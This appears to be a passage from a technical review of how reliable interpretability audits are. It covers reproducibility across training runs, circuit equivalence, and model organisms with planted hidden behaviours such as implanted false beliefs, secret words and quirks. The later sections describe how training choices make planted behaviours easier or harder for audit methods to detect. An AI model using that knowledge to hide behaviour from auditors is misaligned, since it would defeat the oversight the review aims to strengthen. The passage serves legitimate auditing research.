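In the unmodified models, at most 0.8 per cent of the successes of ordinary patching and ordinary DAS relied on neurons outside their normal range, in any model and task. This favours the view that the illusion is uncommon in standard experiments, but the test rarely detects abnormal combinations of neurons that are each within their normal range. In the models with planted pathways, it caught at most 2.6 per cent of the wrong-mechanism successes that involved only such combinations, compared with 80 to 94 per cent of those that involved abnormal neurons.

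Qwen was the exception. Liu and Chen barred DAS from the direction it would normally use and from the main axis of variation in the activations. DAS still succeeded on 154 subject–verb examples, but 49 of those successes relied on abnormal activity in later layers. Liu and Chen call these 49 cases candidates because nobody planted the pathway and later layers may have compensated for the test itself. The same restriction in Pythia-6.9B produced 2,232 successes across three tasks, and none relied on such activity. The real signal in Pythia probably extended beyond the excluded directions.

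An auditor should therefore be most suspicious when an optimiser found the direction and a plain patch at the same place has little effect. In that case, the range of later neurons is worth checking. Failing this check is a strong warning, but passing it rules out only the more visible kind of hidden pathway.

### Could different circuits be the same explanation?

Different circuits can be compatible explanations. A model may have several pathways that do the same job, or a search may pick a different part of one large mechanism each time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the kind of input within a single task and found structurally different circuits that performed the same function. It calls this phantom specialization, because the circuits only appear to be specialised for different inputs. Between 16 and 46 per cent of the edges appeared in only one sample of the data, so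 some of the differences come from unstable searches.

The paper also found that testing whole components, rather than the individual edges in the circuit, raised measured accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85. This coarser test made the circuits look both accurate and specialised, but testing the edges showed that the specialisation was illusory.

Mahale answers that if the circuits in the GPT-2 multiverse were equivalent, they should succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed about 60.3 per cent of the time on whether a prompt came out right or wrong, but circuits with similar accuracy will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

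κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was about 59.7 per cent, so κ was only about 0.015. Knowing which prompts one circuit got right was almost no help in predicting which ones another would get right.

This shows that the circuits are not interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence against a shared mechanism than Mahale suggests. The smallest circuits barely perform the task, so their answers are mostly noise and would not match even if each contained a piece of the same mechanism. Accuracy reached 95 per cent among the largest circuits, but two circuits that accurate could get nearly all their correct answers from the same mechanism and still have a low κ because their few errors fall on different prompts. Mahale varied the analysis, while *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* varied the input, so both could be right about their own circuits.

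A fairer test would compare circuits of about the same size that all perform the task well. Equivalent circuits should make similar mistakes on difficult prompts, where the full model sometimes fails, and should respond similarly when the auditor changes the same internal activation in each.

Sun and Toneva (2026) define equivalence more exactly in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. Two explanations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. Their method can't check every possible model, so it creates two sets of variants by changing components that don't affect the behaviour, then tests whether the sets' internal activations can be told apart. They tried it on networks built to solve one task with six known algorithms. On a scale where 1 means the method could not distinguish two algorithms, those that sorted a list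 had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another and 0.01 with those that counted its items.

These results are encouraging evidence that equivalence can be measured, but the tests compared separate models, not competing circuits inside one model. If an auditor has several circuits for the same behaviour and no good evidence that they are equivalent, it is safer to make claims only about what they share. For example, if one attention head appears in nearly all of them, the auditor can ablate that head alone and report the effect, without claiming to know the rest of the circuit.

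## What changes when the same language model is trained again

The checks so far all use one checkpoint, so they can't show whether a finding would hold if the developer trained the model again. If the developer kept the same architecture, data and procedure and changed only the random seed, the new model would start from different weights and, in most setups, train on the data in a different order. It would probably do about as well on benchmarks, but it might use a different internal mechanism to refuse requests. An auditor needs models from several training runs to find out whether the mechanism changes.

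### Why more prompts do not help

Suppose a researcher adds a refusal direction while the model reads 2,500 harmless prompts, and records the share it refuses. That share can differ from the average for the recipe because of the prompts the researcher happened to draw, and also because of the run the developer happened to train. Let s_w be the standard deviation of results between prompts within one run, and s_b the standard deviation of the true share between runs. If the researcher tests R runs on n fresh prompts each, the standard error of the average is

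SE = √(s_b²/R + s_w²/(Rn))

Suppose s_b = 0.10, s_w = 0.50 (about the most a yes-or-no result can vary) and n = 2,500. With one run, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.0001, so the standard error is about 0.10. It would still be about 0.10 with a million prompts. Five runs of 2,500 prompts each reduce it to 0.045. Almost all of that reduction comes from the extra runs, because five runs of only 500 prompts each give 0.046.

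A paper that studies one run usually reports only the standard error from the prompts, which here is 0.50/√2,500 = 0.01. This is the right figure for a claim about the checkpoint, but it is ten times too small for a claim about the recipe. The researcher can't correct it, because s_b, the standard deviation between runs, can't be estimated from a single run. Even five runs give only a rough estimate of s_b, which widens the 95 per cent interval for the recipe's average to about ±0.12, from the ±0.09 that would normally go with a standard error of 0.045.

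Other findings are yes-or-no, such as "the model has a head that attends to the previous token". The calculation used earlier for retrained SAEs applies to these too. If k independent runs all show the finding, the smallest share of all runs that is compatible with this, at 95 per cent confidence, is

q = 0.05^(1/k)

If a finding holds in the only run tested, we can therefore conclude only that it holds in at least 5 per cent of runs. That minimum rises to 55 per cent if the finding holds in five out of five runs, and to 74 per cent if it holds in ten out of ten. These figures assume that nobody selected the runs, so they don't apply if the developer discarded a run that went badly and released the others.

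### Noisy measurements exaggerate differences

Two models can look different just because the auditor measured each of them imprecisely. Suppose the auditor finds the refusal direction separately in models A and B, ablates it, and records how much the probability of refusal falls on each of 200 prompts. The correlation between the two lists of 200 results shows whether ablation affects the same prompts in both models. Random error in either list lowers it, an effect known as attenuation:

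r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_A × reliability_B)

If the true correlation is 0.9 and each list has a reliability of 0.6, the auditor will measure about 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. That looks like a large difference between the runs, although most of it is noise. Dividing 0.54 by 0.6 recovers the true value of 0.9. The auditor can estimate each reliability by repeating the measurement within one model, for example with reworded versions of the same prompts.

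The corrected correlation is uncertain when the reliabilities are low, and it can exceed 1. The correction also assumes that measurement errors in the two models are unrelated. If the auditor uses the same faulty classifier to count refusals in both, shared mistakes can make the models look more alike than they are. It is best to report the observed correlation, the reliabilities and the corrected figure together.

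This formula doesn't apply to overlaps between circuits, but the split-half overlap described earlier can serve as a baseline. If the split-half overlap within one model is only 0.5, an overlap of 0.45 between two models isn't evidence that they work differently. Before computing an overlap between models, the auditor has to decide which of their components correspond.

### What "the same mechanism" can mean

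Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. If someone retrained the model with another seed, there would be no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 to be the noun phrase heads again, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Head 2 is no closer to head 1 than to head 4. The layer number is meaningful, though, because each layer builds on the ones before it.

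A claim about other runs therefore has to identify heads by something other than their index numbers. Trott calls the four standards mentioned earlier (function, position, stage of training and relations to other components) "axes of correspondence". A fifth axis is configuration, a similar geometric pattern in the components' weights or activations. Two components can match on some axes and not on others.

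An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that came after it will come next again. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that attends to the previous token. Researchers have found such pairs at similar relative depths in models of many sizes, and the pairs emerge at similar points in training. Trott suggests that induction heads recur so reliably because tracking repeated tokens directly helps predict the next one, which is what training rewards. By that reasoning, a mechanism defined by a human concept, such as "deception", is less likely to recur.

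Trott considers only a shared function necessary for calling two mechanisms the same, though matches on the other axes add confidence. An auditor can use the list of axes to restate a finding so that it can be tested on a second run. For example, the auditor could restate "Head 7 of layer 12 detects harmful requests" as "some head near the middle of the network attends to the harmful words, and ablating it reduces refusals".

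### What recurred in fifty training runs

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public collection of repeated training runs for this kind of language model. It adds 45 new Pythia models to the five originals, for a total of ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. All the runs used the same text, but each new seed changed both the initial weights and the way the text was divided into batches, so the collection can't show which of the two caused a difference between runs.

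Most measurements followed the same course in nearly every run. Benchmark accuracy rose at similar times and reached similar levels. Probes for parts of speech, named entities and five other linguistic properties began to improve around step 1,000 of 143,000 and had mostly levelled off by step 10,000.

The runs agreed much less on individual questions. On two multiple-choice science benchmarks, Cohen's kappa between the answers of different runs was only about 0.5 by the end of training. With four equally popular options, that means two runs pick the same answer about 62 per cent of the time. An auditor should therefore be wary of applying an explanation of one reply to another run of the same recipe, because that run may well have replied differently.

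In two of the ten runs at the largest size, 410 million parameters, the training loss spiked and accuracy fell far below that of the other eight. Statistics of these two runs' weights had departed from the usual pattern long before accuracy fell, but van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably from such statistics. Two failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 to 56 per cent. Someone who studied only one run of this size might have picked one of these two without knowing it, so the training loss is worth checking whenever a developer publishes it.

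Trott used nine of the seeds at four of these sizes to study a very simple mechanism, the "1-back" head, which attends to the previous token. The models read ten English stories of about 1,000 words each, and every head received a score for each sentence of n tokens:

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

Here A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of head h's attention at token i that goes to the previous token. A head that always attends only to the previous token scores 1.

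For every model size and seed, the best head's score rose sharply at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens of training. The score curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier and reached higher scores. Their position was less consistent. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, their positions had little in common beyond some tendency for scores to peak in the middle layers.

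The agreement on timing is real but less precise than a correlation of 0.99 suggests. Just before step 1,000, each saved checkpoint is about twice as far into training as the one before it, so heads that emerged a few hundred steps apart could look simultaneous. Any two curves that stay low, rise once and level off at about the same time will also correlate strongly. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not ablate them, so the study shows that the attention pattern recurs but doesn't test whether the heads serve the same function. The study was also meant as an easy case, since findings about refusal would be unlikely to carry over between seeds if findings about 1-back heads did not.

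### Heads that recur and heads that don't

Earlier work on single neurons had found much less agreement. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons had counterparts that consistently activated on the same inputs. The models may still compute the same things, because two networks can spread the same information over different neurons, but a claim about one particular neuron is unlikely to carry over to another run.

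Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, carried out a much larger comparison for attention heads. They trained 26 configurations of small GPT-style models, 50 times each for models with 2, 4 or 8 layers and five times each for the 12-layer GPT-2 small. For each head in one run, they recorded its attention pattern on 100 prompts, compared it with every head in the same layer of another run, and kept the best match. The head's stability is the average of its best matches over all the other runs:

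S(h) = average over runs of [max over h′ of (average over prompts of cos(A_h, A_h′))]

where A_h is the head's whole table of attention weights for one prompt, written out as a vector. Taking the best match solves the numbering problem, since it doesn't matter which number the matching head has.

Attention heads in the middle layers were the least stable. In one 8-layer configuration, average stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and 0.70 in the fifth. The gap between the most and least stable layers was larger in deeper models. Comparing each head with heads in every layer of the other run raised the scores slightly but left the same pattern, so the middle heads had not simply moved to a different layer.

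These scores need a baseline, because even unrelated heads resemble each other to some extent. The first token of a prompt can only attend to itself, so every head's attention matrix has the same first row. For example, a head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token match only in that row, so their cosine similarity is 1/5 on a five-token prompt and 1/50 on a fifty-token prompt. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew longer, and the shrinking contribution of the shared first row could explain part of the fall.

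The baseline probably also varies between layers. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the same early or late layer tend to resemble one another, while heads in the middle layers are more distinct. If a head resembles all the others in its layer, it will easily match one in another run, even if it has no particular counterpart there. Some of the dip in the middle layers may therefore occur because their heads are more distinctive. To correct for this, an auditor can subtract the average similarity between different heads of the same layer before comparing layers.

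Bali and colleagues trained matching models with Adam, a standard training algorithm, and with AdamW, a version that adds weight decay, shrinking the weights slightly at every step. AdamW clearly improved stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLPs, with almost no effect on how well they predicted text. The gain was small in the shallow models with MLPs. AdamW may help by keeping weights from growing large, since layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. This correlation is only weak evidence because, as the rescaling problem described earlier shows, the size of the query weights alone doesn't determine where a head attends.

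They also ablated heads and report that unstable heads matter more in later layers. If that is right, the parts most worth explaining are among the hardest to find again in another run. But the correlations within each layer were small and noisy, and the models were small, with at most 124 million parameters and 9 billion tokens of training text.

The residual stream, which all these heads add to, appeared steadier than the heads. Bali and colleagues measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which does not compare coordinates directly. For each model, it takes the table of similarities between every pair of inputs, and then compares the two tables:

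CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where K_A and K_B are the centred tables. CKA is 1 if the inputs are arranged in the same way in both models, even if one arrangement is turned relative to the other. This is sensible for the residual stream, but a CKA of 0.9 and a best-match cosine of 0.7 are not on the same scale. The comparison is consistent with a stable total built from varying parts, but it can't say how much steadier the total is.

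Some of these measures are stricter than others, so two runs can agree by one and disagree by another. For example, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) note in *From Plato to Aristotle* that stretching all the distances in a model without changing their order preserves each input's nearest neighbours but can lower CKA. They argue that the training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement hold reliably across runs. They prove this for two simple models, but their results on other trained networks contradicted several of the predictions. The auditor should choose the measure that fits the claim. Matching neighbours are enough to show that two runs group the same requests together, but showing that a steering vector will work in both requires much closer agreement.

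### When a direction does not transfer

Suppose an auditor adds the refusal direction from run A to the activations of run B, and refusals don't increase. Run B may still have a refusal direction, because the two runs may use different coordinates.

Every component reads from the residual stream and writes to it through weights. If you rotated the whole activation space and adjusted those weights to match, the model could give the same outputs with different activations. Runs that start from different random weights can therefore end up with different rotations. In a two-dimensional example, refusal might point along (1, 0) in run A. If run B's coordinates are rotated by 90 degrees, refusal points along (0, 1) in run B. The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0, and adding run A's refusal direction, (1, 0), in run B changes whatever run B stores on its first axis.

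If the two runs differ only by a rotation, an auditor can find it. They feed the same text to both models, collect the pairs of activations x_A and x_B at one layer, subtract each model's average, and look for the rotation R that minimises

Σ ‖R x_A − x_B‖²

This problem, known as orthogonal Procrustes, has an exact solution. The auditor computes the matrix M = Σ x_B x_Aᵀ, factorises it by singular value decomposition as M = U S Vᵀ, and sets R = U Vᵀ. A direction r in run A then maps to R r in run B.

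McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared nine seeds of Pythia-70M. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on one run did badly on the others, and from the third layer onwards its explained variance was below zero, which is worse than predicting the average. After McCann rotated the other runs' activations to match the first, the same SAE explained 85 to 99 per cent of their variance. The rotations looked random. Their average distance from "no rotation" was 31.99, close to the value of about √(2 × 512) = 32 expected for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

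Rotation also helped between the checkpoints at steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a single run, raising the SAE's explained variance from −0.86 to 0.73. A direction found early in training may therefore fail later for the same reason.

These results explain why an unrotated direction can fail, but they don't show that the runs have the same features, because explained variance is a weak test of that. In a tiny model that McCann trained to match brackets, random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, almost as high as the rotated activations. A rotation that lines up only the few axes with the most variance could therefore score well. When McCann checked whether features were active on the same tokens, the correlation between Pythia runs rose after rotation from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer, which is a clear improvement but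 far from a match.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. SAEs trained separately on each Pythia run had features pointing in nearly the same directions, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. If the runs differed by a random rotation, a feature's best match among about 4,000 others should be below 0.2. The features may match because the SAEs all started from the same random directions and stayed close to them. The tests with partly random SAEs showed that SAEs can reconstruct activations fairly well even if their directions barely move during training. An auditor can rule out shared starting directions as the cause by starting each SAE from a different seed.

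McCann also proposes rotating steering vectors before using them in another run, but the Pythia experiments tested only unrotated vectors. These changed the output of other runs 1.8 to 10 times as much as they changed the output of their own run. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but the experiments measured only the size of the change, so they don't show that any effect was reversed. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and its largest model has 70 million parameters.

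The simplest check is still the comparison by function, which recomputes the direction in run B without transferring anything from run A. To test whether the two directions also correspond geometrically, the auditor can compare R r_A with r_B, using random directions of matched covariance as a baseline. The text used to fit R should contain none of the prompts used to find or test the directions. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 512 × 511 / 2 = 130,816 adjustable numbers, enough to fit chance patterns in a small sample.

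### Is a fine-tuning effect larger than a rerun?

Many findings about what fine-tuning did to a model come from comparing one base model with one fine-tuned version and attributing the difference to the fine-tuning method. But a second run of the same fine-tuning would also have differed from the first. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured both the difference between the base and fine-tuned models and the difference between runs.

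They worked mainly with Qwen3-1.7B and with SAEs trained on the base model. For each checkpoint, they linked features in layer 14 to features in layer 22 that tended to be active on the same text. In simplified form, the strength of a link is

w_ij = average over prompts of z_i(x) z_j(x)

where z_i and z_j are the strengths of the two features on prompt x. They used 500 prompts, kept the 10,000 strongest links, and measured the distance between two checkpoints as D = 1 − J, where J is the Jaccard overlap of their links.

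The comparison covered three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning. The last column of the table counts the runs that were further from the base model than any two reruns were from each other.

| Fine-tuning | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the rerun range |
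|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.034–0.038 | 0.057–0.061 | 5 of 5 |
| SFT, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.022–0.026 | 0.044–0.045 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, Qwen3-1.7B, 29 steps | 0.030–0.033 | 0.032–0.036 | 1 of 4 |
| GRPO, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.035–0.039 | 0.034–0.039 | 0 of 5 |

In the first row, SFT replaced about 300 of the base model's 10,000 links, while two SFT runs differed from each other in about 180. The effect of SFT is therefore larger than the variation between runs, but a researcher with only one run might attribute all 300 changes to the method, even though many of them would be different after a rerun.

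The statistics need care because there are few reruns. For Qwen, the distance from the base was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns, but that standard deviation comes from only six distances among four runs. Each run appears in three of the six, so one unusual run would shift half of them. Chen and colleagues show that the limit on p-values in the random-network test applies here too. If the base model were just like one more run, the chance that it would be the odd one out among k + 1 checkpoints would be at most 1/(k + 1). Four runs therefore can't guarantee a p-value below 0.20, however large the effect, and it takes 19 to reach 0.05. Chen and colleagues later trained 20 SFT runs, and all of them fell outside, which gives p ≤ 1/21. Even this result assumes that the base model is one more draw from the same process, which is questionable because all the runs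 start from it.

Comparing two training methods can support a stronger conclusion with fewer runs. After 29 steps each, all four SFT runs had moved further from the base model than any of the four DPO runs. If the method made no difference, the two groups would show no overlap, in either direction, only 1 time in 35.

Reinforcement learning may have changed the model's internals despite the GRPO result. If fine-tuning only scattered runs at random around the base model, two runs would tend to be further from each other than from the base, because their separate changes would add up. The GRPO runs were about as far from each other as from the base, so they may share a change that this test can't detect. The model did learn its task, as GRPO raised accuracy on 100 held-out function-calling problems by 36 percentage points. But Chen and colleagues measured the links on general text, where a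 change specific to that task might not appear.

Rebuilding a checkpoint's links on a different type of GPU moved them about as far as changing the seed did. In an earlier version of the analysis, DPO's effect seemed to grow with training, as the number of runs outside the range rose from 0 to 2 to 4 out of four. After Chen and colleagues rebuilt all the links on one type of GPU, the counts were 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the claim. An auditor comparing checkpoints should process all of them on the same type of hardware.

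The base model also needs the same analysis. In the GRPO checkpoint, a few features received a large share of the links' total strength. The base model had the same concentration, with 1 per cent of the active features in layer 22 receiving 42.7 per cent of the strength. A researcher who saw only the GRPO checkpoint could have mistaken this concentration for a result of reinforcement learning.

A reproducible change in the links is not evidence that the model computes its answers differently. Chen and colleagues found that disrupting the layer-14 features whose links appeared only after SFT affected the output about 12 times as much as disrupting matched random features. But if SFT had built a new mechanism from these features, their effect relative to that of the base-specific features should have been larger in the SFT model than in the base model, and it was not.

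All the reruns in each row of the table start from the same base model, so they show only the variation that fine-tuning adds. Variation from the original training, or pretraining, needs a term of its own. With P pretraining runs and F fine-tuning runs from each, the standard error becomes

SE = √(s_p²/P + s_f²/(PF) + s_w²/(PFn))

where s_p is the standard deviation between pretraining runs and s_f that between fine-tuning runs of the same base. Suppose s_p is 0.08 and s_f is 0.06, which together make up the 0.10 of the first example, and there are enough prompts to ignore the last term. Twenty fine-tuning runs from one base give a standard error of 0.081. Four pretraining runs, each fine-tuned once, give 0.05. Few auditors can pay for even a second pretraining run of a large model, so the claim they can usually test is about what a fine-tuning method does to one particular base model.

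## Do findings carry over to other training methods and model families?

Even an auditor who makes claims about only one released model depends on evidence from other models. Nobody has a full list of what a released model has learned, so researchers usually test interpretability methods on model organisms, which are models in which they have planted a hidden behaviour. If a method finds the planted behaviour in nearly every organism but finds nothing in the released model, the auditor will tend to feel reassured.

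How much reassurance is justified depends on how often the method would find a behaviour in the released model, which may differ from how often it does so in organisms. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden behaviour, and the method never gives a false alarm. If it detects a share d of the behaviours that are present, then after a blank result the chance that the model has one is

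P = 0.2(1 − d) / (0.2(1 − d) + 0.8)

With d = 0.9, as measured on model organisms, the chance falls to 2.4 per cent. But if d is really 0.3 for the released model, the blank result lowers the chance only to 15 per cent.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers make most organisms by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on examples that all concern the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that this can make the behaviour unusually easy to detect. They examined 33 organisms built on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents that presented them as true. The others were trained on harmful advice, on a guessing game with a secret word, or, in one case, on lists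 of numbers that gave the model a preference for cats.

Minder and colleagues ran each organism and its original model on 10,000 passages of web text that had nothing to do with the training topic. At the middle layer, for each of the first five tokens, they computed

δ_j = average over passages of (organism's activation at token j − original model's activation at token j)

They translated these difference vectors into words with a technique called Patchscope, which inserts a vector into a prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts. The average share of the top 20 tokens that were relevant to the training topic ranged from 20 to 80 per cent, depending on the type of organism and the model. They also used the vectors to steer the models. When the steered cat-loving model was asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cats.

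To measure how useful this was, they gave the results to a GPT-5 agent that could also send five prompts to the organism and the original model. It identified at least the broad topic of the training for 91 per cent of the organisms. An agent without the difference vectors did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts.

Overfitting is a plausible reason for the traces. If every training example is about cakes, shifting all activations towards cakes improves the predictions on every example, and nothing in the data penalises the shift on other topics. Minder and colleagues tested this by undoing the shift. With u as δ scaled to length one, they replaced the organism's activation h with

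h′ = h − (h·u)u + (h_original·u)u

In all three models tested, the organism then predicted its training documents less well. The Qwen and Llama organisms predicted ordinary text better, as expected if the shift was overfitting. The Gemma organism predicted ordinary text slightly worse, but replacing other directions also had this effect, so the test on ordinary text was inconclusive for Gemma.

A method that detects such a constant shift will do well on these organisms but may fail on a model that acquired the same behaviour through varied training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left little or no readable trace. When Minder and colleagues added web text to 40,000 training documents, even one part in ten weakened the traces considerably, and with equal parts no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. But the Llama model also learned the false facts less well, so the behaviour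 may have become harder to find partly because it was weaker.

### One behaviour, seven ways to train it

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to separate how a behaviour was trained from how strong it is. They built 54 model organisms from OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, which have about 1 billion parameters each, with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military.

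OLMo's developers have published its whole training pipeline and data, so Szablewski and colleagues could change the original training instead of only adding to it. For the "integrated" version, they rewrote or added less than 2.5 per cent of the roughly 378,000 preference pairs in OLMo's own DPO stage and ran that stage again. They made six other versions by fine-tuning the finished model on preference pairs, transcripts that show the quirk, or synthetic documents, with each kind of data used either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated text.

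A quirk that appears more often is easier to find, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until every version showed the quirk about as often as the integrated one. A language model judged whether the quirk appeared in replies to prompts that should bring it out. In a later version of the paper, the OLMo organisms showed the cake beliefs in 23 to 31 per cent of these replies, the Italian preference in 9 to 15 per cent, and the submarines in 75 to 81 per cent. The organisms in the main comparison showed the quirks in at most 1 per cent of replies to unrelated prompts.

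They applied four methods, in each case comparing the organism with a model that lacked the quirk:

- An activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, described the differences. A separate model that did not know the quirk tried to guess it from the descriptions.
- For steering, the guessing model read text that the organism wrote with the difference vector added.
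- The logit lens applied the organism's own output layer to the difference, which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The score is the total probability of quirk-related words among the top 100 tokens, averaged over 35 token positions.
- For the Gemma organisms, a public SAE provided features, and the score was the share of active features whose labels related to the quirk.

Szablewski and colleagues also built a null of the kind described earlier. They set a noise floor by looking for submarines in the organisms trained on food and for food in those trained on submarines.

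Excluding the SAEs and all scores below the floor, the most readable version of a quirk scored 1.2 to 20.4 times as high as the least readable one. The widest gap is in the logit-lens scores for the OLMo submarine organisms, shown here for the last two of the model's 16 layers.

| Training | Examples seen | Replies with the quirk | Logit lens, layer 14 | Logit lens, layer 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
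| Integrated DPO | 385,283 | 80.5% | 0.012 | 0.034 |
| DPO afterwards, mixed | 640 | 77.5% | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| DPO afterwards, unmixed | 368 | 74.9% | 0.101 | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed | 3,040 | 76.6% | 0.008 | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, unmixed | 1,040 | 75.2% | 0.003 | 0.687 |

At layer 15, the five scores have a mean of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.26. The standard error reported for each score is at most 0.06, so testing the logit lens on only one of these organisms would have given a precise score that predicted the others poorly. The choice of layer matters just as much, since the organism trained on unmixed transcripts is the easiest to read at layer 15 and the hardest at layer 14.

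On both base models, the integrated organisms had the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in nearly every comparison. This supports the suspicion that fine-tuning a finished model makes an organism too easy. One logit lens result appears to contradict this: for Italian food, the integrated organism scored highest of all seven. But that score, 0.024, came from layer 7, where Szablewski and colleagues report that no Italian-food organism rose above the noise floor.

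SAEs hardly worked. Of twelve Gemma organisms tested on prompts unrelated to their quirks, only one exceeded the noise floor (0.062 against 0.057). Prompts about military topics gave a clearer signal for the submarine organisms, but an auditor would already have to know the topic to choose such prompts. The test used one SAE on one layer of a small model, with feature labels from a public database, so it is weak evidence about SAEs in general.

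### What else differed between the versions

The training methods in these comparisons differ in number of examples and learning rate as well as in objective. To match how often the quirk appeared, Szablewski and colleagues trained the integrated organisms on several hundred thousand examples and most of the others on a few hundred to a few thousand, often at higher learning rates. An organism that learned its quirk from 368 examples at a high learning rate might be easy to interpret for that reason, whatever its training objective.

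The same problem affects the test of mixing. With activation oracles, adding unrelated text made the quirk harder to read in four of six comparisons and easier in two. This may differ from the consistent drop that Minder and colleagues found partly because they kept the number of quirk documents fixed and let the strength of the behaviour vary, while Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength fixed and let the amount of training vary. For Italian food, Szablewski and colleagues' mixed DPO organism was trained on 256 examples and the unmixed one on 2,560, with a learning rate ten times higher for the mixed one. Minder and colleagues also found weaker traces when they used fewer documents, so the smaller datasets may have left less for mixing to remove. Another difference is that about 36 per cent of the unrelated chat data that Szablewski and colleagues mixed in was duplicated.

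The source of the training examples also mattered. Szablewski and colleagues trained a second set of submarine organisms on pairs that a language model wrote from scratch, rather than pairs adapted from an existing dataset. The new organisms were harder to read with every method the team tried, but the ranking of the training methods changed.

Two organisms that show a quirk equally often can still behave differently in other ways. Szablewski and colleagues also made organisms without training, by giving a model a hidden instruction to show the quirk, and then trained "students" on its answers. Activation oracles identified the quirks more easily in these students than in students of the trained organisms. Both sets of students learned by imitating transcripts, so the difference must have come from the text itself. The most likely cause is leakage, because the instructed models also showed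 their quirks in 1.5 to 12.5 per cent of replies to unrelated prompts.

Access to the original model was important throughout. Without it, the highest logit-lens score for a submarine model organism at layer 15 fell from 0.687 to 0.000012. Activation oracles also did worse, and for Italian food the large differences between training methods mostly disappeared. So an auditor who has only the released model can't rely on a success rate that researchers got by comparing two models.

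### Reshuffled data and a different base model

Szablewski and colleagues checked whether chance in training could explain the differences. They trained each of the seven OLMo cake organisms three times, changing the order of the data. For nearly all of them, the scores varied little between repeats, and much less than between training methods. This resembles the SFT reruns in the previous section, where the effect of fine-tuning was larger than the variation between runs.

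The paper acknowledges that the cake quirk was a poor choice for this test. The quirk was hard to read in most versions, so most of its scores were near the bottom of the scale and couldn't vary much. Scores for an organism that is easy to read might be less stable. All the repeats also started from the same OLMo checkpoints, so they don't show what would happen if the developer trained OLMo itself again.

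Changing the base model had a less predictable effect. Szablewski and colleagues compared how oracles and steering ranked the training methods on OLMo and on Gemma for the food and submarine quirks. The rankings were similar for oracles on submarines and steering on food, but substantially different for oracles on food and steering on submarines.

Those four comparisons don't isolate the effect of the model's architecture. Gemma had already completed its own post-training before it received OLMo's preference data, whereas the OLMo organisms came from OLMo's ordinary sequence of stages. The amount of training also differed, since the organism trained on unmixed submarine transcripts needed 1,040 examples on OLMo and 240 on Gemma. And because each activation oracle is trained for a particular model, a low score on Gemma may come from a worse oracle rather than a better-hidden quirk. To separate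 these two explanations, researchers could test each oracle on an ordinary fact that both models represent, as a positive control.

### Organisms that training has damaged

Narrow fine-tuning can also make a method look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, point out that an organism may show the intended behaviour but have lost much of its general ability. In their example, two cake organisms show the quirk equally often, but one answers ordinary questions normally while the other repeats itself.

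They propose measuring four things besides the behaviour: general knowledge, the quality of chat replies, whether a judge can tell the organism's written reasoning from the original model's, and whether activation differences reveal the training topic. They scale each measure so that 1 means the organism is indistinguishable from the original.

They applied these measures to 80 organisms from an earlier collection called Pando. Each is a version of Gemma-2-2B with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. The released organisms had been trained on one-word answers, and scored 0.86 for chat quality but only 0.47 for the naturalness of their reasoning. Wang and colleagues retrained them on the same rules with DPO, which restored much of what they had lost. The organisms that regained the most knowledge and chat quality tended to become easier to read with the logit lens.

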